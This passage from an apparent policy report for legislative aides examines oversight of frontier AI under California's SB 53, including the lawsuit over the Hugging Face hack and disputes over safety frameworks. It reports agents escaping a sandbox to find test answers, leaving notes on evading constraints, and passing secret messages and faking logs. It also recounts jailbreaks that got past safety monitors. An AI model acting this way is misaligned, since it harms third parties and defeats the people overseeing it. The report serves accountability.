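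The gap for contractors matters because outsiders who work for a company can see its secrets too. In 1994, thousands of pages of internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson reached a Californian professor and the press. Merrell Williams, who had copied them, was a paralegal at one of the company's outside law firms.

None of the four laws in the table clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist. European Union rules protect such people in some circumstances and also cover contractors.

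### The attorneys general's letter

Journalists were nevertheless an important source of information after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drawing on press reports that cited people familiar with the company's practices. According to those reports, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints, and staff had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests.

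In a letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any complaints about safeguards and the names of staff who knew of the events. They demanded that the company not punish whistleblowers, and told it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it ran them safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but it put the company on notice that destroying evidence could bring penalties in court.

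Drawing up most of that list took no technical training. The attorneys general took several of the categories almost word for word from OpenAI's blog post, which mentioned, for example, that models had used exposed credentials on other services. They could tell from the post which records to ask for, which counts against the idea that companies' public accounts are useless.

### California's suit against OpenAI

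Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September. He already had some leverage over the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that OpenAI had signed a binding agreement in 2025, when Bonta cleared its restructuring, that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model.

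At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. On 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Bonta sued.

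In its central claim about honesty, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold them. It alleges that OpenAI had broken its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

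No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta makes them "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as replying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other companies have the same problem, that may be a reason to investigate them too, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

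Others have sued the rest of the industry. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It relies on press reports of other incidents, including a false tip that an AI model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. Under that law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, but the attorney general does not have to.

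### Whether the suit needed SB 53

The heading of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which means an activity that interferes with the rights or safety of the community. It does not cite SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) names the same two grounds. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state sue over breaches of many other laws. But both cited laws are decades older than SB 53, and Bonta could have sued under them if SB 53 had never passed.

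The older Unfair Competition Law has advantages for a prosecutor. The state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. SB 53's ban is narrower and has a good-faith exception.

The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, against $1 million under SB 53, but a court can count many violations in a single case. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted 275,195 violations under that law and a related one on advertising. The judge imposed $1,250 for each, or about $344 million, which an appeal court cut to $302 million. At the maximum rate, 8,000 violations would be enough to cancel out the $20 million that the company in the earlier example gained by lying. A court might reach that number if it counted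 every customer who saw a misleading statement.

This supports the second camp's view that general law can do more than a special reporting statute. But to claim deception, prosecutors need a statement they can test. If OpenAI had published nothing about how it tested its models, Bonta could still have argued that the tests were dangerous, but not that the company had misled people about them. A law that makes companies describe their safeguards gives prosecutors more statements to use, provided they are specific enough to be proved false.

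### What a court can find out

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. The state can request internal documents, send written questions that the company must answer under oath, and question witnesses in person before trial. Lying under oath is a crime. In California, the state can list the subjects it wants to ask about, and the company must send the people most qualified to testify on them.

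Many useful questions need no technical training. A lawyer can ask who approved the removal of a safeguard, when staff first saw an alert, and what they did in the next hour, then compare the answers with emails and logs. For technical questions, each side can call its own expert and cross-examine the other's. A judge or jury therefore hears from two opposing experts, like the novice Goldman describes, while a legislative aide usually doesn't.

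A subpoena does not guarantee an informative reply. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports an allegation that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. If that is true, even the state's chief law officer, who can legally demand records, had to seek a full list in court, where a judge can order a company to produce documents and punish it for refusing.

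Litigation is slow. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. If a case against an AI developer took seven years, the judgment would concern systems long out of use. Evidence can emerge much sooner than a judgment, but legislators may not be allowed to see it. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI's complaint cites court orders in other AI cases that marked training data "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only". Under such an order, even the opposing company's executives generally cannot read the material.

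A settlement can keep evidence secret permanently. Private parties often agree to confidentiality. A state's settlement is normally public, but the documents behind it may stay secret unless the state insists on releasing them. Minnesota insisted when it settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, and about 35 million pages went into a public archive. A legislator could ask an attorney general to seek the same terms from an AI developer, or a committee could subpoena the documents itself.

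Lawsuits also depend on someone noticing a harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Once Bonta's office began asking questions, the number of known incidents rose from one to more than 80. Lawsuits work better for frequent failures than for rare ones. If outsiders had an independent 1% chance of noticing each of 80 incidents, they would have about a 55% chance of noticing at least one. A company with a single near miss, even a far more dangerous one, would have a 99% chance of never being asked about it.

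## Whether a lay reader can catch a broken promise in published documents

A reader can compare a company's published documents on the day it releases a model, without a subpoena, whereas a lawsuit usually has to wait until somebody notices a harm. The clearest test of this so far came in February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

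### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The accusation rests on three passages in two documents. The first is a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. For such a model, the table requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to guard against a model that deceives or works against its developers while the company's own staff use it.

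The second passage is in the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the model the same rating on social media.

The third passage comes near the end of the system card. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time. It conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

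A careful aide could compare these passages in an afternoon without running the model. The aide would need to notice that safeguards against misalignment are separate from safeguards against misuse by customers, which take up most of the system card's discussion.

OpenAI had already replied in a note in the system card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

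| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | A High rating for cybersecurity and large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| What an outsider must find out | Whether OpenAI gave the rating and lacked the safeguards | Also whether the model has long-range autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI kept to its framework, if the model lacks that autonomy |

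The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, but the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the table's column describing the risk, not the one listing the required safeguards. A second table mentions a "misalignment" safeguards report in its row on long-range autonomy, which could mean that autonomy triggers the requirement. But the requirement itself has no such condition, and OpenAI admitted that readers could take it to cover any model with a High rating. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

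### How vague wording defeats the comparison

On the Midas Project's reading, comparing the published documents is enough to show a breach. OpenAI's reading adds a condition, so someone must first find out whether the model has long-range autonomy. That is a technical question, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it.

Other words in the same requirement could cause similar trouble. "Large-scale" has no number attached. The safeguards must meet a "High standard", but the framework refers readers to an appendix of examples for the details, and OpenAI says the appendix is not a definitive checklist.

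OpenAI also interpreted its own promise in the document that readers were using to judge whether the company had kept it. Courts sometimes read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not direct them to read safety frameworks the same way.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Its November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke internal policies, but the allegation concerns the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody with the authority to settle the February dispute has publicly done so.

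That attack weakened OpenAI's defence for its later models. According to the California Attorney General, the agents continued the attack for about two and a half days, which looks like long-range autonomy. OpenAI had rated one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity, so both readings would probably have required safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were now.

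The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's top rating. OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. One test is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had reached Critical, but conceded that this phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

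A number makes a breach much easier to see. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking. An aide can see that the score exceeded the limit, but xAI had left itself room to argue about which models the limit covered.

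### Looking for reports that are missing or late

Checking whether a promised document exists takes even less expertise than comparing documents. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish its first safety report on the model until April. The signatories could establish the delay from those two dates. Google had called the March version experimental, so the dispute was over what counts as a release. A company could try a similar argument under SB 53's exception for evaluation.

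Updates are harder to check than new models. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but it published no new report. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety tests.

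A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model before it was announced. The jump in the score makes this plausible, but only Google's records could confirm it. An aide could establish only that performance had risen sharply and that Google had published no new evaluation.

A published framework may also contain little. xAI's first draft framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the company's own deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 developers with published frameworks. An aide can use such a list to find the documents, but has to read each one to learn whether it contains any commitments.

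### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the one SB 53 requires. It describes three tiers of risk, with the third the most dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a further complaint from the Midas Project that OpenAI had since released three models without publishing a tier for any of them: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. An aide can check this just by searching the three models' reports for the word "tier".

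OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law and called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

The missing tier for loss of control matters most. A reader can work out that Astra belongs in tier 3 for cyberattacks, because the definition of that tier repeats the older framework's definition of "Critical" almost word for word. No tier is missing for harmful manipulation, because the new framework defines none. It defines three for loss of control, but the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess that risk. Readers therefore had no rating for the danger that the July attack had brought to public attention.

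Even here OpenAI has a defence, because it promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Either OpenAI assigned a tier and left it out of the report, or it decided that assigning one was not appropriate or practicable. A committee could send a one-page letter asking OpenAI which of these happened.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic also has two documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework defines risk tiers but ties no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the voluntary policy's core commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

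An aide has to find out which document a company has named as its legal framework before looking for a breach. A company that breaks a promise made only in another document has not clearly broken its duty to follow the framework, though the ban on misleading statements could still apply if the company claimed to be keeping that promise.

### What graders find

Several groups have scored these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study also found that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise.

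*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining what the framework's text requires and what it merely encourages or allows. A guarantee is a demanding test, because a policy that leaves the final decision to company leaders, as OpenAI's does, will usually fail it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which appeared soon after the framework was published, made a more modest criticism. It called the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

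In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored badly.

Supporters of disclosure cite the 2024 scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in that edition to 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies between editions, so the fall does not prove that each developer became more secretive.

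Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* graded SB 53 itself against ten principles. It rated the law's coverage of three as partial, five as vague and two as absent, and concluded that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". SB 53 was not meant to cover some of the principles, such as data stewardship.

Before relying on any such score, an aide should ask whether two people who graded the documents separately gave similar marks. Simple agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders each label 80 of 100 commitments "vague" and the rest "precise". If they chose at random at those rates, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 80%, a common measure called Cohen's kappa gives

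(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A study with a kappa of 0.375 would be weak grounds for telling a committee that one company's framework is slightly better than another's.

### Fourteen statements from one report

The statements below paraphrase parts of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The last column shows whether an aide could settle each one using only public documents, without help from OpenAI, a specialist or a court.

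| Statement | Check needed | Can an aide settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published the report on 5 February 2026 | Existence | Yes |
| This is the first launch OpenAI has treated as High for cybersecurity | Comparison with earlier reports | Yes |
| OpenAI also expanded its set of simulated network attacks for two earlier reports | Comparison with those reports | Yes |
| Only one earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved any of the three simulated attacks that the new model failed | Comparison with the results table | Yes; the table contradicts it |
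| The framework's wording on internal safeguards is ambiguous | Comparison with the framework | No; readers disagree |
| Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one safeguard | Records | No |
| The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, found the safeguards sufficient | Records | No |
| OpenAI began monitoring internal use of its models five months earlier | Records | No |
| The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards in about ten hours | Records | No, but the institute could confirm it |
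| The model does not reach High for AI self-improvement | Technical | No |
| The model scored 90% on a public test of attacks on web applications | Technical | No |
| A filter catches more than 90% of cybersecurity content | Technical | No |
| The model has a low propensity for misalignment | Technical | No |
| New ways around all the safeguards will be hard to find | Technical | No |

The aide can settle four of the 14. A committee with subpoena power could probably settle four more from records and witnesses. These totals depend on which 14 were selected. The aide could probably settle fewer from a random selection, because most of the report concerns test results and safeguards.

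The contradiction in the fourth row is real but has little bearing on safety. In the text, OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving a simulated attack called Leaked Token, but the results table shows that this model failed and GPT-5.2-Codex passed. The overall pass rates match the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. An aide who found it would still have a good reason to ask who checked the report.

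Figures that agree prove less than figures that conflict. The testers' hours for the two campaigns, 1,375 and 2,151, add up correctly, but that doesn't show that anyone did the work.

The aide can settle four of the statements, but none of them shows whether the model is dangerous. The aide can notice when a company contradicts itself, but can't detect errors that are consistent across its documents.

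### Two promises rewritten

Lay readers could run a comparison check on many more statements if companies wrote their promises differently. Both promises below come from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The numbers in the rewritten versions are illustrations, and specialists would have to choose the real ones.

The first is the promise to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A version that an aide could check might read:

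> Before we release a model, we will rate it from tier 1 to tier 3 for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control. [Name], who chairs the Safety Advisory Group, will sign the three ratings, and we will print them on the first page of the model's report. If a rating is missing, we will postpone the release.

Under this version, the aide would look for three numbers and a signature. All three releases in the Midas Project's second complaint would have been clear breaches.

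The second promise is not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high unless extra measures "sufficiently minimize risk". The GPT-5.3-Codex report shows how much that phrase allows. In 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks, methods that got past the safety monitor on all six of the forbidden requests used in the test. OpenAI decided that these were no reason to delay the release, since other safeguards remained and it would fix the gaps. The decision may have been sensible, but the promise would have allowed it just as easily if testers had found 60. A stricter version might read:

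> The UK AI Security Institute, or another tester we have named three months in advance, will spend at least 200 hours attacking the safeguards of any model in tier 2 or 3 for cyberattacks before we release it. If the tester finds more than two universal jailbreaks, we will not release the model until a repeat test finds none. [Name] will publish the hours spent and the number of universal jailbreaks found on the day of release. If we break this rule, we will suspend public access within 72 hours.

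Who does the testing matters as much as how many hours they spend. OpenAI noted that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. The British institute found one in about ten hours. A company that promised only a number of hours could meet its target by hiring weak testers.

Precise promises also put pressure on the people doing the measuring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its commitments to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. After xAI set its 50% limit for lying, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. An aide can confirm that the score is within the limit, but not whether xAI had made the model more honest or only better at the test.

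## Whether incident reporting brings in the incidents that matter

Frameworks and transparency reports cover what a company plans to do and what it found before a release. The state laws rely on incident notices to report what has gone wrong since. California had required these notices for just over six months when OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The state agency that receives the notices judged that OpenAI did not have to file one.

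### Who knew what, and when

While testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

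| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents; agents hijacked a German website | Nothing |
| June and July | Agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | The attack, but not whose agent it was |
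| 20 July | OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | A separate escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Who was responsible |
| 4 September | Reuters linked OpenAI to the German website | The episode in May |

OpenAI might have had to report the intrusion, but it did not connect the attack with its own testing until days after the victim, Hugging Face, had stopped it.

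The German website is a harder case for an overseer. OpenAI had classed the episode as a research finding, and the public learned of it only from journalists, more than three months later.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must file a notice only for a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define this term identically. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four categories of such incidents.

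| Category | What must have happened | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this level |
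| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

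Only the deception category applies before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to file a notice under the weights category until somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn little it didn't already know from a rule limited to massive damage or loss of life. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm results.

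### Applying the deception category

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably used deceptive techniques, because they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have used every available means to finish a task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this.

The evidence became stronger in late August. Mission Local reports that outside investigators, whom OpenAI had let in, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear example of deceiving a monitor. But the law covers deception only if the model uses it "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so a company could still argue that the agents had some other purpose.

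The exemption for tests is also open to dispute. KQED reads it as covering OpenAI's evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The text supports their reading, because it exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to learn whether agents would deceive the company or attack a stranger. KQED's reading would exempt much of what happens during internal testing, when companies often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

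An earlier case fits the exemption better. KQED describes an experiment in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed test system and send a message. The model did so, and the exemption would presumably cover the requested escape. But the model then went further and worked out a route to the wider internet, so even here a lawyer could argue about where the test ended.

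Arnold and Llerena expect the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths. The law provides no scale for measuring the increase in risk. A specialist might have put the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack at 0.1% before July and 0.2% afterwards. That increase sounds material when described as a doubling, but not when described as a rise of a tenth of a percentage point.

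An incident must meet all these conditions to be reportable. If a company's lawyer saw an 80% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the test exemption would not apply, and a 30% chance that the court would find a material increase in risk, the chance of all three would be about 19%, assuming they are independent. The lawyer could honestly advise that no notice was due. Arnold and Llerena see this as backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but the developer owes them one only if both are already true.

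### The state's answer

In CalMatters' transcript of the 10 August hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the Office of Emergency Services had received any reports through its reporting portal. Jonathan Snow, of the office, did not give a number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the incident "did not meet the threshold", a point he attributed to Bauer-Kahan's earlier remarks.

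Bauer-Kahan then listed the conditions as she understood them, including injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. She is the legislator responsible for overseeing the law, and the official's agency receives the notices, but they agreed on the answer without mentioning deception, the only category that could have applied. An aide with the four categories on one sheet of paper could have suggested asking which condition of the deception category the office thought was missing.

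The office later defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary incidents, since the state would learn little about AI from a notice that a thief had stolen an OpenAI employee's laptop. But the July incident was unusual, as Snow had told the committee, because no human directed the intrusion.

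A narrow rule also saves officials less work than it might seem, because the law covers so few companies. If five developers each filed 80 notices a year, about the number of incidents alleged in the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, the office would receive about eight short forms a week.

### What an empty portal can mean

The office receives notices through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The number of notices filed so far does not appear to be public. The annual summary due from 2027 may not help much, because the statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, limits it to critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. An event will probably not appear in the summary if the developer decides that it falls outside the definition and files nothing.

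Even an official count of zero would therefore be weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because companies may have called incidents something else, as OpenAI did with the German website. At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and declined to classify the Hugging Face incident until the company had finished its investigation. The hearing was 20 days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If California's 15-day deadline had started with that announcement, it would have expired on 5 August.

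A company may also not know about incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the committee that the company searched about 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems through an internet connection left open by mistake. SB 53's reporting section does not require anyone to search old logs, so a company that never looked would have had nothing to report.

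One of the models involved in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model. The statute encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with such models. Guru suggested that lawmakers consider lowering the threshold, because less capable models can now do dangerous things too.

KQED warned in July that other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, might have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one within weeks.

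An aide can learn more from a developer's silence if the developer would be likely to report an incident when it had one. Suppose an aide thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer lost control of a model in the past three months. If the rules are so narrow that the developer would report only one such event in ten, hearing nothing lowers the aide's estimate to 47%. If the developer would report nine in ten, hearing nothing lowers it to 9%. The calculation assumes that developers never file false alarms. A wider definition of a reportable incident would make both the notices and their absence more informative.

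### What the notice would have left out

If OpenAI had decided to file, its notice could have been very short. The following invented example covers all four points that California requires:

> Date: July 2026. Reason for reporting: a model used deceptive techniques to subvert our controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Description: during an internal test, AI agents reached the internet and entered another company's systems. We have stopped the test. Internal use: yes.

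According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a developer that learns more after filing a report may amend it but does not have to, so the state could receive only the short original report.

The table sorts six of Arnold and Llerena's questions about the incident by whether a lay overseer could use the answer. They credit some of these questions to the researcher Stephen Casper.

| Question | Would the notice answer it? | What a lay overseer could do with the answer |
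|---|---|---|
| How long did the company take to notice? | No | Count the days, and ask what the monitoring staff saw |
| Had staff seen similar behaviour before? | No | Ask what the company changed afterwards |
| How soon did the company alert the victim? | No | Compare the date with the victim's account |
| When will testing restart, and with what safeguards? | No | Ask who approved the restart |
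| How hard was it to escape the test environment? | No | Ask a specialist |
| What instructions and incentives did the agents have? | No | Ask a specialist |

Most of these answers are dates or plain facts that take no technical training to understand. Four more boxes on California's form would let an official see whether a company was slow, had ignored a warning or had kept a victim waiting. False answers would also be easier to expose than a false judgement about risk, because the answers could be checked against emails and logs.

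The committee learned more from voluntary testimony than it would have from the form. Lindsay explained that three unusual conditions together made the incident possible: an improvised way for agents to pass information between tests, an unusually persistent model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Bauer-Kahan thought such accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. But a company can choose what to include in a voluntary account. Arnold and Llerena add that companies attract more scrutiny by volunteering information than by staying quiet, which gives them a reason to stop volunteering it.

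### How aviation finds out about near misses

Bommasani and colleagues compare incident reporting for AI with the system in aviation, where regulators have spent decades trying to learn about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

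In 1976, the US government started a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it, so the aviation regulator does not learn who filed a report. The regulator also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Airlines have a separate legal duty to notify accident investigators of certain events, including a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. No one has to decide whether the fire demonstrates a materially increased risk of a crash. An AI law could use an equally plain trigger, such as a model gaining access to a computer system that its developer had not authorised it to use.

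Government monitoring of aviation still missed many incidents. In the early 2000s, NASA surveyed about 24,000 airline pilots by telephone. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the answers suggested at least twice as many near-collisions, bird strikes and runway incursions as other government monitoring had found. NASA at first refused to release the results, saying they could damage public confidence in airlines, but relented under pressure from Congress. A National Research Council review later found weaknesses in the survey's design and data, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

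The gap between incidents and reports is probably larger in frontier AI, where the definition of an incident is vaguer and the reporting system is much newer. A legislature could look for this gap as NASA did, by paying for an anonymous survey, in this case of developers' employees. The survey would cost little compared with an audit and would not require access to any model. The results would be rough, because employees might exaggerate or describe the same incident several times, but officials could compare them with the number of notices.

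### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI published its own request 18 days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

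Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields like hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report any deception, but an incident would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable.

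The table applies each rule to this summer's known incidents. Public accounts of the smaller ones are brief, so some answers could change.

| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Agents hijack a German website | Probably not | Only if they could have compromised confidential information | Yes |
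| An OpenAI model leaves its sandbox and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

OpenAI's wording would cover the incident that had embarrassed it most, but might leave out two others linked to its models. The request is mainly about monitoring, so unless the state also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect and record such an event without having to tell anyone.

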